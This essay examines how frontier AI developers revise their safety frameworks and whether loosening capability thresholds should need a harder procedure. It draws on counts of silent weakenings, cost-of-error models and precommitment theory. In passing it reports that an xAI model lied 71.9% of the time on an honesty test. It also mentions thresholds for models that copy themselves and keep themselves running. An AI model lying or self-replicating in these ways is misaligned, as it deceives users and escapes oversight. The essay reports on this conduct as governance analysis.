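# Procedural safeguards against loosening AI capability thresholds

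## What is a capability threshold, and what counts as loosening one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on severe risks from their models, commonly called safety frameworks. These state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, the risks these frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that do AI research at the level of human experts.

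A framework centres on a conditional promise. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay the model if necessary. In the primer's example, a model could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also keep the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

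A capability threshold is a described level of ability that, once a model reaches it, triggers promised safeguards such as security, monitoring and limits on access. Part of the appeal of this conditional promise is political. People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can sign the same promise, because it requires little of the sceptics beyond running the tests. Their agreement depends on the promise still being in force when a model reaches the threshold.

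### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and then judges from all the evidence whether the model has reached the threshold.

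A model at the High threshold needs security controls during development and, in biology and chemistry, safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. The 2025 text sets no standard for those safeguards, so OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified one.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had cyber capabilities at the upper threshold, Critical. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before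 any model reached those thresholds, but the rewrite was still in progress at the time of the Axios report.

### Who writes and revises the frameworks

The developers write these documents themselves, and at first nobody required them to. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, and all twelve had some provision for updates.

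Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Under both, developers still set their own thresholds.

AI companies can also change their own capability thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its board and oversee its safety policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Neither company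 requires a stricter process for weakening its framework than for strengthening it. Outsiders have sometimes thought these documents were more binding than they are. A personal post from February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledges that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always been able to revise its policy.

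### How a written commitment weakens

A loosening is a change to the written framework that lets a more capable model proceed, or lets the same model proceed with weaker safeguards. A tightening is the reverse. Developers' changelogs and successive versions of their frameworks contain several kinds of loosening, some easier to spot than others.

The most obvious way to loosen a threshold is to raise it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially. The next version covered only a model that "has been used" to do so, so a model that has the ability but hasn't been used that way now stays below the threshold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, prints the two texts side by side. DeepMind's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened".

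A developer can instead keep the threshold unchanged and weaken the safeguard it triggers. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the tier of protection that Anthropic attached to its first seriously dangerous capabilities. Before May 2025, the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and state-compromised. That month, according to its policy's changelog, Anthropic extended the exclusion to insiders who were either.

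A company can also change a threshold so that reaching it leads to further study instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for any model that reached its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", at which it would evaluate the model further and speed up its preparation of safeguards. It had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

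In the same revision, Anthropic replaced a fixed 6× buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would change a model's abilities. Its reason was that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

Finally, a commitment can become a recommendation, as when Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the whole industry in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The shift was partial. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the company still commits itself to at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

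A framework can include permission to loosen safeguards later. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a marginal-risk clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards or proceed because rivals' models already pose similar risk. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI listed the clause in the changelog when it added it, but using the clause would not be a revision, so a rule that governs only revisions would not cover its use.

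A developer can also loosen a threshold by changing the tests used to decide whether a model has reached it, while keeping the threshold's wording the same.

### When the direction is unclear

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice between February and July 2026. The threshold concerns AI that takes over so much of AI research that progress speeds up dramatically. Under Version 3.0, from February, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, replaced that historical baseline with a hypothetical one. A model now crossed the threshold if AI capabilities overall advanced at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and if the doubling was plausibly due in large part to automation, so that the trend "could lead to even greater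 acceleration". Anthropic also added an alternative criterion, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

The July text, Version 3.4, keeps the second route and narrows the first. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

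AI could greatly speed up research while everything else slows down, leaving overall progress constant. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Suppose instead that the supply of chips stalls and computing power adds nothing, while AI tools raise the gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. The total gain is still ninefold, as in a normal year. Without AI it would have been threefold, so AI has fit two years of that slower progress into one.

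Under the April wording, the pace of progress has therefore doubled, and the model crosses the threshold as long as further acceleration is possible. Under the July wording, the model does not cross it, because progress is no faster than in the fastest earlier stretch, which also ran at ninefold a year.

Anthropic says in its July changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case. The threshold is meant to detect the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and if the slowdown elsewhere keeps offsetting the help from AI, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue. Anthropic adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

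Whether this is a loosening depends on which earlier text is used for comparison. The July test is plainly looser than the April test, because every case that meets it would also have met the April test, while some cases that met the April test no longer qualify. The comparison with the February text is less clear. Anthropic (2026) explains in its online revision log that it meant the February wording to refer to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. On that reading, a year of merely steady progress would probably not have crossed the February threshold either.

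Judged against the threshold's stated purpose, the July text looks like a repair. Under the April test, a model could cross the threshold and later fall back below it while contributing exactly as much as before. In the same example, if the supply of chips recovered, the year's gain would rise to 27-fold, but the expected gain without AI would rise to ninefold. Progress would then run at one and a half times the expected rate, which is below the threshold. The argument against the change is that a company in which AI does this much of the research may be hard to oversee whether or not total progress accelerates. The route for a model that could replace the entire research staff covers only the most extreme case.

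Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". The company limits two promises to such models: outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, and a delay in development if the company holds a clear lead over its rivals. Narrowing the threshold would therefore make both promises cover fewer models, even if their wording stayed the same.

Other changes tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It lowered the harm required from damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 to damage comparable with COVID-19 or worse, but raised the ability required from significant help for a threat actor to standing in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. There is no common unit for calculating the net effect. Zhu traced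 306 changes to existing commitments across seven developers, and 54 were mixed in this way. In one, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, but also began to ask for strong additional evidence that the mitigations would withstand attack.

A redline, a marked-up copy showing every text change between two versions, does not settle whether a change counts as loosening. Anthropic published one for the April revision. Zhu found five material changes in it, and Anthropic nowhere states whether two of them strengthen or weaken the policy. Zhu coded four as weaker and the fifth as an addition. Anthropic had told readers that neither of its two main edits significantly changed the substance of the policy.

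Written rules help coders classify changes to commitments. When language models repeated Zhu's coding three times from the same codebook, their agreement with the final codes for what had happened to each commitment was about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests that coders can apply the rules consistently. It is weaker evidence that the rules are right, because no human other than Zhu coded the changes and the rule for the hardest cases, that a mixed change counts as weaker, is a stipulation.

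An asymmetric procedure is a rule of revision that asks more of a loosening than of a tightening, and it cannot operate until someone has decided which of the two a change is. A developer that decides alone can call a loosening a clarification, in good faith or otherwise, and take the easier path. If mixed changes count as loosenings, the harder path will also catch honest repairs. If they count as neutral, a developer can carry a large loosening through behind a small tightening. Someone also has to fix the version against which to compare, as the April and February texts show. The main proposals all face this problem in some form:

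- Advance notice: the developer publishes a proposed change a set time before it takes effect, with or without a period for comment.
- Outside or higher approval: a board, a trust or an independent party must agree before a loosening takes effect.
- Ratchet rule: a standard may move only in the stricter direction, with or without listed exceptions.
- Sunset clause: a rule, or an exception to it, ends on a set date unless the responsible body renews it.
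- Pre-set revision schedule: the developer announces, before it knows the results, when it will reconsider a threshold and on what evidence.

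## How often have developers weakened their frameworks, and could readers tell?

Whether loosening needs a special procedure depends partly on how often it happens and whether outsiders can see it. Zhu's *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, made the first systematic count, covering 43 framework versions from the twelve developers that have published frameworks. Seven had revised their framework at least once, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs in full. Five of the other seven were Anthropic revisions published with a redline, so every change in them was already visible.

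Zhu traced 710 commitments, which are statements that bind a developer to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer text and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then listed the new commitments.

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly they are bound, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its strength does not count.

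For every material change, Zhu then read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu coded a change as announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the developer pointed to the commitment, or to a group of commitments specific enough to locate it, but left out the direction. All other changes were silent. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

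### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's account. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision made 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The unannounced share is therefore 57% (24 of 42) under the strict count, which includes partly announced changes, and 24% (10 of 42) under the lenient count, which excludes them. One of the 10 unannounced changes concerned outside scrutiny. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the revision keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers this change.

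The table gives Zhu's results for each revision. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
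| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Developers published accounts of their changes for eight revisions. Those accounts omitted 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These rates exclude xAI's changes because xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

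Long explanations did not help readers much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about Version 3.0, yet a reader could identify only 28 of the 86 material changes from that text. One change it never mentioned was the end of its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Revisions with more separately listed items tended to have lower strict rates, though the correlation is rough because there were only eight revisions. This pattern is one reason Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change.

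The redline of Anthropic's April 2026 revision marked all five material changes, but on a strict reading, the prose accounts published with it did not mention two of them. Anthropic's separate compliance document lists the changes across four versions, but readers cannot check that list because the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts.

The language models that applied Zhu's codebook agreed less on whether a developer had announced a change than on the change's direction. On the announcement question, two models not used in the original coding scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

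The strict rate still held up fairly well. On a sample of fifty commitments, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. Both rates also depend on how finely a framework is divided into commitments. Counted by section, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

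### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs, and their overall share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out. Zhu's rules count mixed changes as weakenings, and without them the share is 70%.

The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, so it does not measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. Counting them all that way would be too generous, since a new clause may require very little of a company. The 75% figure also gives every commitment the same weight. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them counted as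 one change, as did Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions.

Developers disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. The contrast was sharpest in DeepMind's April 2026 revision, where the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. This revision was one of the few that mostly strengthened a framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a lower tier of thresholds for less extreme risks. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also raised the security standard for models open to misuse.

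Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. Changelog writers may simply be more eager to describe additions than weakenings.

The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but less likely to make its direction clear. The coders agreed least on whether the direction was clear. Zhu's significance test for the gap also treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account and probably the same writers. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight revisions, which supports the result, though in one of the seven it is only two percentage points.

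### What happened to the thresholds

Most of these commitments concern security, governance, testing methods and disclosure rather than capability thresholds. Zhu's category for triggers and thresholds contains 69 material changes, but some of these are to rules about when to run tests. For the 60 with an account, the strict rate was 60% and the lenient rate 18%. Developers therefore left about one in five of these changes unmentioned, and mentioned another two in five without making clear which way the threshold or trigger had moved. Zhu does not break this category down by direction, so the 75% figure may not hold for thresholds.

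Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the threshold required AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". For a model that reached it, Google recommended the third security level on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Seven months later, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

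*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announces "sharpened" definitions but does not mention the missing figure. Zhu coded the change as a partly announced weakening.

The 2x figure was only an example, and Zhu's codebook normally excludes changes to examples. The same edit also narrowed "can or has been used" to "has been used", which loosened the threshold regardless, but the removal of the number is harder to classify. Outsiders can no longer tell whether a doubling would count. DeepMind may now regard a smaller acceleration as substantial, or it may require a larger one. "Historical rates" also has no end date, so if AI tools have already sped up research in recent years, including those years in the baseline would make the threshold harder to reach.

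Other developers also dropped numerical triggers. Anthropic used to require a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model it had assessed. In Version 3.0 of its framework, it moved to risk reports every three to six months. It described the new schedule but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger. The Korean company Naver replaced a trigger based on a sixfold gain in performance, and said so in its press release.

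xAI's missing number had already caused trouble before it disappeared. In August 2025 the company published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied half the time or more on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the figure with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing any explanation.

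Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed a framework's text but kept the same version label. Most changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the passage that sets out which models its framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model that matched the capabilities of the most advanced models without exceeding them. A procedure that starts only when a developer issues a new version would miss a change like this.

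### Other checks on the frameworks

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that runs a public log called the Watchtower. The log records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, as well as apparent violations. It collects cases without a fixed method for measuring how common they are, so it cannot provide a rate to compare with Zhu's. However, it also covers how companies apply a rule whose wording stays the same, which a comparison of texts would miss.

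One of its cases is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators who examined the text found no ambiguity. If a company can avoid a requirement by interpreting it narrowly, it has less need to revise its framework, and a procedure for revisions would not apply to the interpretation.

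Another approach is to grade frameworks as they stand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept.

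Grades of this kind are weak evidence of whether a threshold is in the right place. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and they note that a developer could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. Their employer, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Two developers revised their frameworks during the scoring, so the old and new versions could be compared. DeepMind lost marks for making its thresholds less precise and for replacing three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI lost marks for saying it "may" do several things it had previously committed to, including outside testing of its safeguards.

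xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Critics of self-written rules worry most about a sequence like this, though it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

Stelling and colleagues warn that without changelogs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from a promise. They cite Anthropic's Version 3.0 as a better example because the company explained it at length. However, Zhu's figures for the same revision indicate that Anthropic gave reasons for the main change, the end of its promise to pause unilaterally, but left readers to find dozens of smaller changes themselves.

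In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios also notes that several of the seven reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. The reviewers assessed a few prominent promises, some of which Zhu also counted, so their conclusion adds only limited independent support.

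### How much of this a procedure could have changed

Nobody has yet worked out how many of the 230 weakenings were mistakes. Zhu recorded their direction but did not judge their merits. Some will have fixed commitments that were badly written or impossible to test, as one would expect when companies revise their first attempts at a new kind of document. There is also no comparable count for safety standards in other industries, so it is unclear whether it is unusual for three in four changes to be weakenings.

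The case for making changes easier to see does not depend on that answer. Critics cannot challenge a bad loosening, or accept a good one, if they do not know about it. Even a board or trust with the power to approve changes could miss many of them if it relied on summaries like those the companies published.

The twelve traced pairs contain an average of 19 weakenings each, and Anthropic's Version 3.0 contains 56. Requiring separate approval for every weakening would probably overwhelm reviewers with minor edits. Any such procedure therefore needs a way to select the changes that matter, which gives considerable power to whoever selects them.

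Visibility alone may not prevent the most important changes. Anthropic announced that it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. Meta's changelog listed the end of its flat ban on releasing high-risk models, and OpenAI's listed the new marginal-risk clause. All three changes went ahead, but the companies disclosed them after deciding on them, and none of these studies tests whether earlier notice or an outside veto would have changed the outcome.

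## Why make loosening harder than tightening?

Zhu did not judge whether the weakenings were mistakes, so counting them is not enough to justify making loosening harder than tightening. Three arguments support doing so. First, a mistaken loosening may do more harm than a mistaken refusal to loosen. Second, a developer is under the most pressure in judging its own threshold when a model is about to cross it. Third, staff and rivals have little reason to act on a commitment that the developer can easily undo.

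### What each mistake costs

Suppose a developer must choose between its present threshold and a looser one. Let p be the probability that loosening is right, meaning that the looser threshold would be safe enough. If the developer loosens wrongly, the cost is L. If it wrongly keeps the line, the cost is D, which covers needless delay and wasted effort. The expected costs are:

- loosening: (1 − p) × L
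- keeping the line: p × D

Loosening has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L is less than p × D, or equivalently when p > L ÷ (L + D).

If L = 10 and D = 1, the developer should loosen only when the probability that loosening is right exceeds 0.91. (These numbers, like all the others in this section, are illustrations, not estimates.) Tightening requires a much lower probability. A needless tightening causes a loss of D and a wrongly loose threshold causes a loss of L, so tightening is warranted once the probability that it is needed exceeds D ÷ (L + D), or 0.09.

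The bars for loosening and tightening come from the same comparison. Whichever threshold is in the text today, the developer should use the strict one unless it is at least 91% sure that the loose one is safe. This rule favours strictness but does not protect existing wording, so a threshold that was too loose from the start is no harder to tighten because it came first.

L is probably often larger than D, because a developer can end a needless delay when better evidence comes in but cannot recall model weights that a terrorist group has stolen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, urged developers to err on the side of caution because the science of evaluation was at an early stage and no empirical studies showed that safeguards prevent catastrophes.

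The same assessment warned that private companies may not fully account for risks to the rest of society, much as no single company is held responsible for climate change. This matters even if a company judges the evidence perfectly. If it counts only 2 of the 10 units of harm as its own, its bar for loosening is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. It would therefore loosen at a probability of 0.75, although the bar for society as a whole is 0.91.

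For some thresholds, though, D is larger than L. Rivals may already offer models with the same ability, so a mistaken loosening adds little danger, while the safeguard takes security staff away from more useful work. With L = 1 and D = 3, loosening is right above a probability of 0.25, and tightening only above 0.75. A procedure that made loosening harder would then make the worse mistake more likely.

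Anthropic's main reason for its February 2026 revision has this form. In GovAI's summary, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anyone who accepts this must include a large harm to safety in D. The argument from the harms of error therefore has to be made separately for each threshold. It is most convincing where the harm would be irreversible and no rival already offers the same capability without safeguards.

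### Judgement under pressure

A developer may also misread the evidence. Suppose L is still 10, D is still 1, and the true probability that loosening is right is 0.75. Keeping the line has an expected loss of 0.75, and loosening has an expected loss of 2.5. A developer that misreads the probability as 0.95 will loosen, because 0.95 is above the required 0.91, and will expect to lose 0.5 rather than 2.5.

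An old remedy for foreseeable bad judgement is to decide beforehand. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional claim that such precommitment is a decision made calmly to prevent a later one made in passion. Under Elster's stricter formal definition, as the philosopher Verbeek reports it, people bind themselves when they act now so as to have fewer options later than they otherwise would. By that definition, a framework that a company can rewrite at will is not a precommitment, and neither is a rule that only slows rewriting, because the company can still rewrite the framework.

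Making loosening harder than tightening assumes that the earlier judgement was better. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the myth, they know in advance what the Sirens' song does to people, so they can trust his earlier orders. A developer that loosens its threshold may be giving way to commercial pressure, but its later judgement may also be better informed, because it has tested models that did not exist when it chose the threshold.

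Elster came to doubt that self-binding describes politics well. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Company commitments can also bind others. Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of Anthropic's Version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. A rule that binds successors is harder to justify than one that binds only the people who made it, since the successors never agreed to it and may know more.

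The most direct evidence of pressure also comes from Karnofsky. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally if it had declared that a model had crossed either of its next thresholds, for biological and similar weapons or for automated research. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. This is one insider's account of one company, and he had a reason to stress the pressure because it was part of his case for the revision. At least one change fits his description, since Anthropic relaxed part of its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first activated ASL-3 protections. But the timing would also fit if Anthropic had only learned late that the standard needed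 changing.

The pressure he describes affected judgements about models, whereas a procedure for revisions would protect only the written thresholds. A developer that cannot easily loosen a threshold has more reason to find that its model falls below it. Vague wording makes this easier. The Federation of American Scientists noted that no one had defined a "substantial increase" in risk, and that developers facing costly safeguards could exploit the ambiguity. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the wider criticism that loose definitions stop thresholds from working as effective triggers. Making loosening harder could therefore make developers' assessments less honest, unless someone outside the company also checks them.

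### Commitments that other people rely on

A commitment can also influence people before it takes effect. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government with good aims and accurate knowledge can still do badly by choosing the best action at each moment. In one example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never pay for flood protection, they would not build there. But they correctly expect that once the houses are there, the government's best remaining choice will be to protect them. So they build houses, and army engineers then build dams and levees.

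Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people's actions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose takes those actions as given, so it ignores how expectations of its choice shaped them. Its choice will match the best overall plan only if expectations had no effect on what people did earlier, or if those actions make no difference to the outcome.

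Safeguards can work in the same way. Long before a dangerous model exists, a developer's staff decide how much effort to put into securing it. If they expect management to loosen the threshold whenever security is late, they have less reason to hurry. The model is then ready before its security is, and at that point loosening may be the best option. This can happen even if no one is careless or dishonest.

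Some evidence suggests that commitments change what staff do. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) in chemistry and biology without something very much like its policy. His Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

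Karnofsky attributes these results mainly to the fact that everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly backed the goal, so missing it would be embarrassing. He thinks the threat of a pause mattered less. The next tier, ASL-4, carried the same promise to pause, yet preparations for it lacked urgency because the goals seemed daunting and abstract. A commitment motivates people only if they believe the company can and will keep it.

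Some outsiders also say that people relied on Anthropic's promises. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes people who wanted to beat China to powerful AI and dismissed the risk that China would steal the model weights, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Another, in the LessWrong discussion of the same piece, wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen few specifics. GovAI's authors, by contrast, already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

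There is less evidence about rivals. Karnofsky expects some companies close behind the leaders to treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity, so rivals would have a reason to speed up even if they fully believed the commitment. GovAI worries that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could use its loosening as an excuse to loosen their own. If they do, L should also include the harm from those loosenings.

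Kydland and Prescott suggested making policy rules difficult and slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass rules that take effect only after two years. This delay would apply equally to tightening and loosening, so it supports keeping rules stable but not making loosening harder than tightening. The case for making loosening harder also depends on how expectations affect preparation, because staff have more reason to prepare if they expect a threshold to tighten and less if they expect it to loosen.

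Emergency exceptions can also undo the commitment. Anthropic's first policy allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The Federation of American Scientists objected that this exception could undermine the policy's other commitments if Anthropic could invoke it whenever it considered another developer reckless.

### A higher standard of proof or a harder procedure?

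The decision rule supports a higher standard of proof for loosening, but it doesn't specify who should decide, how long the decision should take or whom the developer must tell. A developer that counted everyone's losses and read the evidence accurately would apply the 0.91 bar on its own, so requiring extra approval would only add delay.

The case for a harder procedure must therefore also assume that the decider is biased or that nobody else can check whether it is. Requiring a higher probability before loosening does not solve either problem. Suppose a developer overestimates every probability by 0.20, up to a maximum of 1. It will be certain that loosening is right whenever the true probability is 0.80 or more, so even a rule requiring complete certainty would allow some loosenings whose true probability is below the required 0.91. Correcting this takes a second judge or an outside check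 on the developer's judgment.

Honest developers can need a procedure too, because outsiders who hear only that a company is 95% sure cannot tell whether that figure is accurate or inflated. A company that wants staff and rivals to rely on its commitments may therefore accept a check that it does not need for its own decision-making.

A procedure for revisions doesn't help when the same bias stops a developer from tightening, which does just as much damage. Suppose the looser threshold is already in force, and the probability that it is safe is 0.75. The probability that the stricter one is needed is then 0.25, well above the 0.09 required for tightening. A developer that misjudges this probability as 0.05 will keep the looser threshold, at the same expected loss of 2.5. Because the developer proposes no revision, the procedure never begins.

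### When delay costs safety

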